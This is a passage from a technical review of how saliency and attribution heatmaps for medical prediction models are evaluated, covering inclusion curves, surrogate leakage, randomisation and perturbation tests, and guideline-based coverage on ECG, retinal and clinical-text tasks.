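The surrogate makes a prediction from the visible pieces, and the software records the log-likelihood of the true label. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.01 scores −4.61, so confident errors cost the most. The average over the test set is one point on the inclusion curve, and repeating the procedure for different values of $n$ gives the rest. The iAUC is the average height of the curve:

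$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n\sim \text{Unif}(0,100)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{surr}}\big(y\mid m(x,\text{top}_n(e))\big)\big].$$

Values closer to zero are better.

Jethani and colleagues measured the curve at 13 values of $n$, close together near 0 and 100% but far apart in the middle, and joined the points with straight lines. With this spacing, the points at 25, 50 and 75% together make up 60% of the weight in the iAUC, and the four points at 10% or below make up only 12.5%. A doctor in a hurry is more likely to look at the brightest tenth of a heatmap than at the brightest half, so the iAUC mostly reflects larger displays than such a doctor would use.

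### Why one surrogate scores every method

Giving the masked inputs to the original model would be simpler, but that model was not trained on masked inputs. An older procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by training new models on the inputs masked by each attribution method. Comparing ten methods at the 11 sizes between 0 and 100% would require 110 training runs. Jethani and colleagues took 22 hours to train one surrogate for the retinal photographs on a single graphics processor, and at that rate the 110 runs would take about 100 days. *IROF* (2020), which proposes a test that needs less computation, estimates that ROAR would take 241 days on eight processors for that paper's own comparison.

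Retraining also lets the new model learn from the shape of the mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows this with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. Given one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the L2X predictor classified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, because the selector had learned to encode the digit in its choice of pixel. An evaluator trained on random masks reached 11.4% from the same pixels, about as good as guessing among ten digits. Random masks contain no information about the label, so that evaluator could not learn to infer the digit from the choice of pixel.

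*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) describes a similar effect in models retrained on artificial logic problems. Masks from methods such as Integrated Gradients rarely passed on extra information in simple problems but did so consistently in more complicated ones. Puli and colleagues also prove that ROAR can give its best possible score to an encoding explanation.

A single surrogate has to predict from a very large number of subsets. On complete inputs, the surrogates' AUROCs were within 0.004 of the original models' on all three tasks, but this check does not cover small subsets. In the 2021 work, each piece stayed visible with a probability of one half. With 125 pieces, about 98% of training examples would then show between 40 and 60% of the tracing, and the surrogate would almost never be trained on the top 10% alone. The 2023 definition requires only that every subset has some chance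 of appearing.

### Partial inputs that score above full ones

Jethani and colleagues first gave the seven class-dependent methods the true label to explain. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it. Label leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a surrogate that predicts better from a few pieces of the input than from many.

To separate leakage from estimation error, Jethani and colleagues compared methods in pairs. SHAP-S is SHAP with the surrogate in place of the original model, and FastSHAP is its one-pass version. Both explain a single class. Their distribution-aware counterparts, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, never receive the label, so with a perfect surrogate they could not beat the full input on average, and any excess measures estimation error. FastSHAP-KL scored slightly above the full input on the retinal photographs,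 as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score by more, and the researchers concluded that leakage was the main cause. They found the same contrast between SHAP-S and SHAP-KL on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures in ten classes.

This reasoning is most convincing for the ECG, where neither distribution-aware method showed a notable excess, and weaker for the retina. Puli and colleagues cite the retinal experiment as a case in which errors in the surrogate let small explanations outscore the full input, and they construct an example to show how far such errors can go. The label is 1 if two features, $x_2$ and $x_3$, differ, and 0 if they agree. Two other features, $x_1$ and $x_4$, are noise. A faulty surrogate assigns probability 1 to label 1 when given only $x_1$, and probability 1 to label 0 when given only $x_4$. An explanation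 that shows only $x_1$ when the label is 1 and only $x_4$ when it is 0 therefore gets a perfect score of 0, although it shows only noise.

The retinal test set has another problem, which would remain even with a perfect surrogate. In the full collection, 73.5% of the photographs are normal, but Jethani and colleagues drew their 2,500 test images in equal numbers from the five grades. The surrogate had therefore learned from mostly normal eyes but was tested on a set in which 80% were diseased. Lemma 2 does not cover this mismatch, because it assumes that the test cases follow the same distribution as the probabilities.

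For example, suppose that 10% of people in the training data have a disease and half of all people have a certain sign. The probability of disease is 19% with the sign and 1% without it. In a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the full input scores −0.95. An explanation that hides the sign's status when the sign is absent scores −0.92, because the surrogate then assigns ill people without the sign a 10% chance of disease instead of 1%. The partial input scores higher even though the method never used the true label and the surrogate made no error.

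### Scores when the methods explain the predicted class

In the second comparison, the class-dependent methods explained the class that the model predicted, as they would have to in a clinic. The table gives the iAUC that Jethani and colleagues report for each method. The last two rows are calculations of what a guesser would score without seeing any input, and are not from their paper.

| Method | Type | RBBB | Retinopathy | Readmission |
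|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not run |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | Predicted class | −0.069 | −1.988 | not run |
| FastSHAP | Predicted class | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | Predicted class | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | Predicted class | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
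| SHAP | Predicted class | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated Gradients | Predicted class | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | Predicted class | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Guess from the dataset's class shares | Baseline | −0.273 | −2.493 | −0.693 |
| Equal probability for every class | Baseline | −0.693 | −1.609 | −0.693 |

For RBBB, which 7.75% of the recordings show, the first baseline is

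$$0.0775\ln 0.0775 + 0.9225\ln 0.9225 \approx -0.273.$$

All ten methods do much better than guessing. Converted to a typical probability for the true label (a geometric mean), their scores range from 88% for SmoothGrad to 93% for REAL-X, compared with 76% for guessing. REAL-X and Grad-CAM are effectively tied, since the 95% confidence intervals for their original scores are −0.075 to −0.064 for REAL-X and −0.076 to −0.064 for Grad-CAM.

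Doing better than guessing is easy on this task, however. A ten-second tracing contains about a dozen heartbeats, and RBBB normally alters all of them. A widened QRS complex covers two or three of the 0.08-second pieces. Keeping a random half of the pieces would leave between one and three complete complexes on average, along with fragments of the others, and that might be enough for a good network to detect RBBB. A randomly ordered map would therefore be a stricter baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

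On the retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL has the highest score, −1.400, and its confidence interval does not overlap with that of second-placed Integrated Gradients. Five of the ten methods score below −1.609, the value for giving every grade a 20% chance. Their maps may still be useful, because the mismatch between training and test data lowers every curve's starting point. With nothing visible, a surrogate that had learned the grade frequencies would start near −2.49. Dividing each predicted probability by the grade's frequency in training, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, would remove most of this disadvantage.

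No method does well on all three tasks. Grad-CAM is second on the ECG and last on the retina. REAL-X is first on the ECG and ninth on the retina, while Integrated Gradients is ninth on the ECG, second on the retina and last on the text. The distribution-aware methods have the better average on the ECG (−0.072 against −0.100) and on the retina (−1.63 against −1.69), but the retina difference is small compared with the gap of 0.48 between FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X. In theory, the best possible map for iAUC is distribution-aware, but the three distribution-aware methods need not win, because none of them optimises iAUC directly.

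Jethani and colleagues therefore make no general recommendation for explaining the predicted class. They advise developers to draw the inclusion curve for their own model and check how much of its performance remains at the display size they want. Computing time may also matter. For the retinal images, FastSHAP-KL took 2,918 minutes to train and then explained all 2,500 test images in about half a minute, whereas SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes to explain them.

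### Ranking maps for a model that predicts little

On the discharge summaries, every score lies between −0.635 and −0.614. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the true outcome of 53.0% with the worst method and 54.1% with the best, against 50% for a coin toss. LIME and SHAP-S tie for the best score, but their confidence intervals overlap with those of SHAP and SHAP-KL. Their lead over Integrated Gradients is statistically clearer, but a difference of one percentage point is unlikely to matter to a doctor.

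The scores could not have been much better, because the full text predicts readmission only moderately well. If the model's scores are roughly normally distributed in both groups of patients and its probabilities are well calibrated, an AUROC of 0.775 on balanced data corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −0.57. Even a map that ranked all the useful words first could gain only about 0.12 over guessing. A low iAUC on such a task may mean that the map is poor, that the evidence is spread over many words, or that the text contains little evidence. Comparing the curve with the full-input score helps identify the last case but cannot distinguish the first two.

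The unit of explanation is also smaller than a discharge summary. The test set has 584 summaries, but the table of running times lists 3,063 items, so the methods apparently explained 128-token segments one at a time. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, whose data processing the experiment follows, combined the predictions for a patient's $n$ segments with the formula

$$P = \frac{P_{\max} + P_{\text{mean}}\,n/c}{1+n/c}, \qquad c = 2.$$

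With five segments, the highest prediction receives 29% of the weight and the average 71%. A heatmap of one segment would explain only part of a risk calculated this way, and a reader would also need to know the predictions for the other segments.

These notes probably come from the older MIMIC-III, although Jethani and colleagues name MIMIC-IV as their source. Their table of running times is headed "MIMIC-III", and their counts of 34,560, 2,963 and 42,358 are identical to those that Huang and colleagues obtained from MIMIC-III. That database covers intensive-care patients treated at the same Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so the results may not apply to people leaving an ordinary ward.

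### Informative parts and the parts the model used

The iAUC depends on the true labels and the surrogate, not on the original model. It therefore measures how much the highlighted parts reveal about the condition rather than faithfulness to the model. In the earlier example of a network that detects RBBB from an electrical hum, a map marking the QRS complexes would score well because those complexes predict RBBB, even though the network ignored them. Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining the data from explaining the model. For explaining the model, they recommend replacing the true labels with labels drawn from the model's predictions.

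A method can score highly without examining the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a test on film reviews with an evaluator that was also trained on randomly masked input. The researchers chose words by how strongly they were associated with the model's predicted label, using no other information about the model. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, within the margin the researchers had set for passing as a genuine explanation. A method could likewise score highly on readmission by highlighting "metastatic" whenever the model predicts a return to hospital, even if the model relied on something else.

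The experiment was also limited in size. Jethani and colleagues trained only one prediction model per task, so the confidence intervals don't account for how retraining might change the ranking of the methods. On the text, REAL-X failed to train with any of five settings and Grad-CAM was also absent, so they compared only eight methods.

The experiment also involved no clinicians. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues had asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked first, averaging 1.08, and also had the best score from the randomly masked evaluator. Among the other three methods, L2X had the highest evaluator accuracy, at 54.0%, but the radiologists ranked it last.

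## Tests of whether ECG explanations are stable and depend on the model

To test whether a heatmap reflects the network, researchers must change the network or the input and record the effect. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments in *Signal or noise?*, covering 12 attribution methods and nine diagnoses, including RBBB and LBBB.

The study used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, recorded at the University Medical Center Utrecht between 1997 and 2020. Each network received a median beat, a single noise-reduced heartbeat that the ECG machine's software computes by aligning the beats in a recording. The median beat preserves the shape of the QRS complex, which defines bundle branch block, but loses the timing between beats. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, the P waves disappear and the beats come irregularly. Because the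 median beat does not show this irregularity, a network has to detect atrial fibrillation mainly from the missing P wave.

Arends and colleagues trained ten 22-layer convolutional ResNets for each diagnosis, each from different random starting weights, for a total of 90 networks. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The labels came from the same commercial software that computed the median beats, except where a physician had corrected its report, so the networks partly learned to imitate that software.

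Nearly all the ECGs went into training. The test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, with 239 showing RBBB and 115 showing LBBB. Applying 12 methods to 90 networks on these test ECGs gives 1.46 million heatmaps, almost all of the "more than 1.5 million" in the paper. The findings about heatmaps therefore rest on about 250 patients.

Five of the methods were gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The other seven are variants or relatives of these:

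- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map.
- DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference back to the input.
- DeepLIFT-SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several references.
- GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the ECG and randomly chosen references.
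- Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of joining.
- The last method adds SmoothGrad's noise to Integrated Gradients.

### Agreement between methods on the same prediction

If two methods describe the same network's response to the same ECG, their maps might be expected to look alike. Arends and colleagues smoothed the maps slightly and computed the Pearson correlation between each pair,

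$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores for point $i$. A value of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Closely related methods sometimes agreed. GradientSHAP and the noisy version of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation fell to 0.34 for DeepLIFT-SHAP, which belongs to the same family. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of only 0.37, although Guided Grad-CAM is computed by multiplying the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Correlations between unrelated methods were all low.

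Gumpfer and colleagues argue that methods which disagree about the same model and recordings cannot all track the model equally well. Arends and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, because the methods measure different quantities. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, illustrate this with a linear model, whose sensitivities $w_i$ and contributions $w_ix_i$ can rank the inputs differently.

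Maps that highlight the same points can also have a low correlation if only one of them keeps the sign. The maps $(0, 3, -3, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 3, 0)$ mark the same two points equally strongly, yet their correlation is 0. In Captum, the software package that Arends and colleagues used, saliency returns absolute values by default, whereas Integrated Gradients keeps the sign. This difference may explain some of the low correlations.

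Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model either. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents a toolkit that converts ECG models to a common format, runs several explanation methods with recorded settings and draws the results on a standard ECG chart. In its example, saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM highlight the P-wave region of one tracing, while Integrated Gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM highlight other parts. Jang and Jo take the agreement among the first four as a sign that the network relies on the P wave. However, SmoothGrad averages saliency maps and Guided Grad-CAM contains Grad-CAM, so their agreement is closer to two independent results than to four. A toolkit makes such comparisons easier to repeat, but it cannot determine which map is right.

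### Agreement between retrained networks

Arends and colleagues also compared maps from the ten networks they had trained for the same diagnosis, which differed only in their random starting weights. Most methods had a mean correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM was the least consistent at 0.29, and SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82. Grad-CAM varied most from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Averaged over methods, the correlation ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart muscle) to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block (a delay between the upper and lower chambers). RBBB and LBBB fell within that narrow range.

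A hospital that retrains its model may therefore see quite different heatmaps even if the predictions are just as accurate. Arends and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should receive the same attributions. But that principle applies to models that give the same output for every possible input, and two networks with similar accuracy may not. One network might detect RBBB from the second peak in lead V1, and another from the long S wave in leads I and V6. Both would be accurate because the two signs usually occur together, but their faithful heatmaps would differ.

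In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to tests that alter the input slightly and check whether the map stays the same. Such tests largely don't account for changes in the model's output, so a poor score may reflect a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. A high score can be equally misleading, because a program that only highlighted the steepest part of every tracing would reach a correlation of 1 across all ten networks without using any of them.

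Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by disturbing the ECG points marked for network B and measuring network A's performance. If it fell as much as when they disturbed the points marked for network A, the maps would contain little information specific to either network.

### Maps from a network with random weights

A randomisation test detects methods whose maps do not depend on what the network has learned. Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. For all methods, the correlation with the original map dropped within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's AUROC. For most methods, it ended near zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it declined more slowly, and some correlation remained when all the weights were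 random.

Guided backpropagation is also the best-known method to fail this test on images, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A random network can still produce a structured map, because the signal's shape affects which of the network's units are active and therefore how large the gradients are around each wave. Taking absolute values makes the resemblance easier to detect, since two maps with large values around the QRS complex correlate even if the signs of their gradients are unrelated.

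This may also explain part of SmoothGrad's high consistency across retrained networks, because any part of its map that follows the shape of the ECG will be the same for every network. The error would be hard to notice in bundle branch block because the QRS complex is both the most prominent part of the signal and where the diagnostic evidence lies.

To save computing time, Arends and colleagues ran this experiment only on the network that detected atrial fibrillation, so they did not test whether maps for RBBB or LBBB depend on the learned weights to the same degree. Passing the test would not prove that the maps are faithful, because a method that returned random numbers would also end near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other checks, citing known shortcomings of randomising from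 the output downwards.

### Disturbing the highest-scored points

In the last experiment, Arends and colleagues replaced the points that each method scored highest, 1% of the input at a time, up to 30%, and measured how much the network's performance fell. If a map is faithful, performance should fall rapidly, because the replaced points are the ones that the network used.

| Method | AUROC after replacing the top 30% |
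|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT-SHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad's map reduced the networks to guessing, while Grad-CAM's left them almost intact.

The way of replacing points comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their concern was leakage through the shape of the mask in tests that retrain the network, such as ROAR. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after replacement. The information about the class in the altered image is

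$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The other two terms describe the effect of the mask's shape, and they cancel if the mask is nearly impossible to recognise in the altered image. Suppose the task is to detect whether an object is on the left or the right, and an accurate map leads to the object's removal. A retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the hole, so the map scores badly. Rong and colleagues make the holes hard to see by filling them with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise. They found that retraining then hardly changed the results, so they could omit it and save up to 99% of the computation.

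Arends and colleagues also did not retrain the network. They replaced each point with a value interpolated from its neighbours and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Without retraining, the network cannot learn to use the shape of the mask to make predictions, but it may fail just because the altered ECG differs from those it was trained on.

### One hospital and one architecture

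In a published letter, *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the general conclusion that these methods have limited reliability, but note that all the data came from one centre and all the networks had one type of architecture. Nobody checked the results on data from another hospital. The instability could therefore come partly from the dataset or from ResNets rather than from the attribution methods, and the critics ask for tests on other architectures, such as transformers.

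The choice of settings has also been criticised. Arends and colleagues adjusted the number of samples and steps until further changes made no visible difference to the maps. This common practice doesn't settle which reference input to use for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) points out that a reference of all zeros doesn't correspond to any state of a living heart. It uses a resting ECG instead, shifted to match the phase of the tracing under study, because a misaligned reference produces inconsistent scores.

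*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) reports more favourable results. Removing the 20% of features with the highest scores reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when features were removed at random. Randomising the weights also changed the maps substantially, so the maps contained some information about that network. This is compatible with the Utrecht finding that most methods pass the randomisation test.

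Arends and colleagues recommend that anyone using attribution maps justify the choice of method and test it on the task at hand. They also point out that a heatmap shows a location but not which feature mattered there, a limitation that improving these scores would not remove. If a T wave is highlighted, the network could have responded to its height, its shape or the length of the interval that it ends. A highlighted QRS complex doesn't reveal whether the network responded to its width or to its second peak.

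### Why Grad-CAM ranks first in one study and last in another

Grad-CAM was the weakest method in the Utrecht perturbation experiment, but it did best in an earlier comparison of 11 methods, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It also ranked second of ten in Jethani and colleagues' inclusion test on RBBB, where SmoothGrad ranked last.

| Study | Input | Change to the input | Grad-CAM | Saliency or SmoothGrad |
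|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | One lead, 8 seconds | Replace 16-point windows with their mean | First of 11 | Saliency joint ninth |
| Jethani and colleagues | Lead V1, 10 seconds | Keep the best 0.08-second pieces and hide the rest | Second of 10 | SmoothGrad last |
| Arends and colleagues | Eight leads, one median beat | Replace single points with noisy interpolated values | Last of 12 | SmoothGrad first |

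The measures that Suh and colleagues used explain part of the conflict. Their networks detected premature beats, and two of the three scores measured whether the map marked the beats that experts had labelled as premature. Grad-CAM scored 0.485 on overlap with those beats, and the next best method scored 0.315. Coarse maps are well suited to marking whole beats, but these two scores test plausibility. On the third score, which measures the effect of altering the input, Grad-CAM barely led Integrated Gradients, by 0.888 to 0.885. Saliency scored only 0.346. Guided backpropagation had exactly the same values as saliency on all three scores, which is unlikely for two different methods and suggests that the software computed the same map twice.

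Scattered changes can damage a network's performance more than changes to one connected area. When Wang and Wang masked pixels in images given to a classifier, masking random pixels at first lowered its output faster than masking pixels in the order of their Grad-CAM scores. Masking random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM had marked lowered it even more. The isolated holes evidently disrupted the network as well as removing information.

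Replacing single points, as the Utrecht study did, may therefore favour the speckled maps of saliency and SmoothGrad over the smooth maps of Grad-CAM. Suh and colleagues replaced whole 64-millisecond windows for every method, which removes most of that advantage. Arends and colleagues compared the 12 methods only with each other, so it is unclear how far the AUROC would have fallen if they had altered 30% of the points at random.

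In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) compared 13 explanation methods on two networks for atrial fibrillation. One network used only 0.6 seconds of the ECG at a time, and the other used the full ten seconds. They replaced the points each method scored highest with either interpolated values or zeros. The table shows how quickly the networks' errors grew, and higher numbers are better. Deep Taylor decomposition is a relative of LRP that passes back only evidence in favour of the class.

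| Replacement | Network | Deep Taylor | Grad-CAM variant | Gradient × Input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | Short-term | 0.546 | 0.427 | 0.270 | 0.129 |
| Interpolated | Long-term | 0.817 | 0.601 | 0.240 | 0.087 |
| Zero | Short-term | 0.209 | 0.232 | 0.529 | 0.252 |
| Zero | Long-term | 0.306 | 0.297 | 0.712 | 0.303 |

The ranking reversed between the two tests, even though the networks and maps were the same. When values were replaced with zeros, the Grad-CAM variant did slightly worse than a random order. Gradient × Input has a built-in advantage in that test because $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the linear estimate of how much the output would fall if $x_i$ became zero. Goettling and colleagues had also scaled every ECG to lie between 0 and 1, so a zero was a sudden drop to the bottom of the tracing.

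They preferred interpolation because interpolating random points barely affected the networks until about 70% of the points had changed. Arends and colleagues' test is harsher because they added noise. If the figure of 0.25 is in millivolts, the noise is about as large as a tall P wave, and scattering it across the beat could impair the network's performance wherever it falls. Researchers who work on images have the same problem, so *MambaLIFT* (2026) repeats its main test with blurred pixels instead of an average colour.

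A one-dimensional network combines the leads in its first layer, so its Grad-CAM map is a single line over time, as *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* describes for its own network. This loses no distinction between leads when there is only one, as in the studies by Suh and Jethani, but with eight leads Grad-CAM gives them all the same score at each moment and cannot single out V1 for RBBB.

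The map in the Utrecht experiment may also have been coarse in time. Arends and colleagues write that their network halves the length of the signal every two layers. If this is literally true, 22 layers would shrink a beat of 500 points to a single cell, and a map from the last layer would be flat. The network may actually shrink the signal less, or the researchers may have used an earlier layer.

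Coarseness is probably only part of the explanation. If a median beat covers 0.8 seconds, 30% of it is 0.24 seconds, twice the minimum QRS duration for complete RBBB. One block of that length over the QRS complex would erase it from every lead. An AUROC of 0.92 suggests that Grad-CAM often marked other parts of the beat.

In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in a test where the right location was largely known. They trained two types of network to predict the height of the P wave, R peak or T wave, which gave six cases. Only saliency gave its highest scores to the correct part of the beat in all six. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP favoured the R peak even for networks that predicted the height of another wave. Those maps may still be right, because a network could use the R peak to find its position in the beat.

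**Keeping or removing the evidence.** RBBB appears in every beat of a ten-second tracing, so a method does well in an inclusion test if its top pieces contain one or two complete QRS complexes, as those from smooth maps tend to. To do well in a removal test on the same tracing, the method would have to mark every QRS complex. A median beat has only one complex, but the evidence is repeated across the leads, so a removal test favours methods that can mark the relevant points in each lead.

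Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, they do not show how much each choice contributed. A developer who wants to use Grad-CAM for an RBBB model cannot rely on any of the published rankings and would have to repeat the tests on that model, using more than one kind of replacement and a random order for comparison.

### Faithfulness scores and correct predictions

Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, found a further problem with comparing models, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained two networks to detect a dangerously long QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Both networks were given pictures of single heartbeats, but one set had a plain black trace and the other had the same trace with the area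 under it coloured according to the length of the interval.

The researchers tested eight explanation methods on 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy. They measured faithfulness by altering the highlighted regions and recording how far the predicted risk fell. The network with coloured input had higher scores than the network with plain input for every method. With guided backpropagation, for instance, the medians were 0.62 and −0.12.

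That network also detected far more of the at-risk beats, 85 compared with the other network's 23. Within its own predictions, the median faithfulness for guided backpropagation was 0.70 on beats it classified correctly and −0.09 on beats it missed. The rank correlation between faithfulness and predicted risk ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across methods. When Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly, the network's advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for three methods it reversed.

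This is probably largely because a predicted risk cannot fall below zero. Altering the input can lower a prediction of 0.90 by up to 0.90, but it can lower a prediction of 0.05 by at most 0.05. It can also raise the lower prediction by up to 0.95, which would give a negative score. A missed case therefore gets a low score even if the map correctly marks the little evidence that the network used.

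Grad-CAM's median was about zero for both networks. The researchers attribute this to stretching a coarse map over a thin line. The sample was small and included several beats from each person, but the same pattern appeared in recordings from a second visit.

Comparing two models by their average faithfulness may therefore measure which one detects more cases. It is fairer to compare them on cases where both give similar predictions. But testing only correct predictions leaves out the errors that a clinician would most want an explanation to reveal. Suh and colleagues, for example, included only correct predictions with a probability above 90%, so their ranking doesn't apply to a model's mistakes.

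## Agreement with diagnostic guidelines and marked lesions

Researchers can also compare a heatmap with medical knowledge. Guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat shows bundle branch block, and eye specialists can outline the lesions in a photograph. The researchers set this reference region before looking at any heatmap, then calculate how much of each map falls inside it.

### Reference regions drawn from ECG guidelines

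Gumpfer and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network on PTB-XL for each of four conditions: RBBB, LBBB, atrioventricular block and myocardial ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle). Two cardiologists marked where the evidence for each condition should lie on a standard heartbeat of 500 time steps. For atrioventricular block, they marked the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and is longer than normal in this condition. For ischaemia, they marked the ST segment, which lies between the QRS complex and the T wave and shifts up or down in this condition. For both kinds of bundle branch block, they marked the whole QRS complex.

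The researchers computed maps with 13 gradient-based methods, using only patients whose condition the network had correctly detected. They kept only positive scores, which count as evidence for the condition. Coverage is the percentage of the total score that lies in the marked region:

$$\text{Cov} = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\,R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}$$

Here $R^+_{b,l,t}$ is the positive score for heartbeat $b$, lead $l$ and time step $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it.

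A wide region captures a large share of any map, even a meaningless one. Normalised coverage corrects for this by comparing the map with one made of random numbers:

$$\text{NCov} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}-\text{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}{100-\text{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}$$

A normalised coverage of 0% is chance level, and 100% means the whole score lies in the region. Integrated Gradients places 96.2% of its score in the RBBB region, compared with 31.9% for random numbers, so its normalised coverage is (96.2 − 31.9)/(100 − 31.9), or 94.4%. For ischaemia, it places 29.0% in the marked region, compared with 38.1% for random numbers, so its normalised coverage is about −15%, which is worse than chance.

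The table gives normalised coverage in per cent for six of the methods. The last row uses the ECG signal itself as the "map".

| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | RBBB | LBBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient × Input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.0 | −2.9 | 12.3 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
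| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Raw signal | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Only Gradient × Input and the three methods with the SIGN correction stayed above chance on all four.

### Why bundle branch block is an easy test

The QRS complex is usually the tallest part of the heartbeat, so a method whose scores grow with the height of the signal will mark it whatever the network has learned. The raw signal contains no information about the network, yet when treated as an explanation it has a normalised coverage of 42.3% on RBBB, well above SmoothGrad's. This figure may understate the advantage of following signal height, because the calculation drops negative values, including the deep S waves.

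The marked region is also broad. Random scores are spread evenly over the heartbeat, so their coverage of 31.9% implies that the QRS region takes up about a third of the beat. At 75 beats per minute, that is roughly a quarter of a second, twice the minimum QRS duration for complete block. The region is the same in all 12 leads, so marking lead V4 counts fully towards the score of an RBBB map, although the RBBB criteria do not mention that lead.

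Gumpfer and colleagues measured the dependence on height as the rank correlation between absolute scores and absolute voltages. The correlation averaged 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.67 for LRP-ε across the four conditions. Some of this correlation follows from the formulas, because Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients (with a flat baseline at zero) both multiply by the voltage.

The SIGN correction replaces the voltage with its sign. For Gradient × Input, the score becomes

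$$e_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Suppose the gradient is 0.2 at an R peak of 1.5 millivolts and 1.0 at a point in the ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts. Gradient × Input gives the R peak a score of 0.3 and the ST segment 0.1, although the network is five times as sensitive to the ST segment. With SIGN, the scores are 0.2 and 1.0.

Plain gradients don't depend on the voltage either, but they fell below chance on ischaemia. One likely reason is that a depressed ST segment lies below zero. If a further drop would raise the predicted probability of ischaemia, the gradient there is negative, and the coverage calculation discards it. Multiplying by the sign of the voltage makes the score positive.

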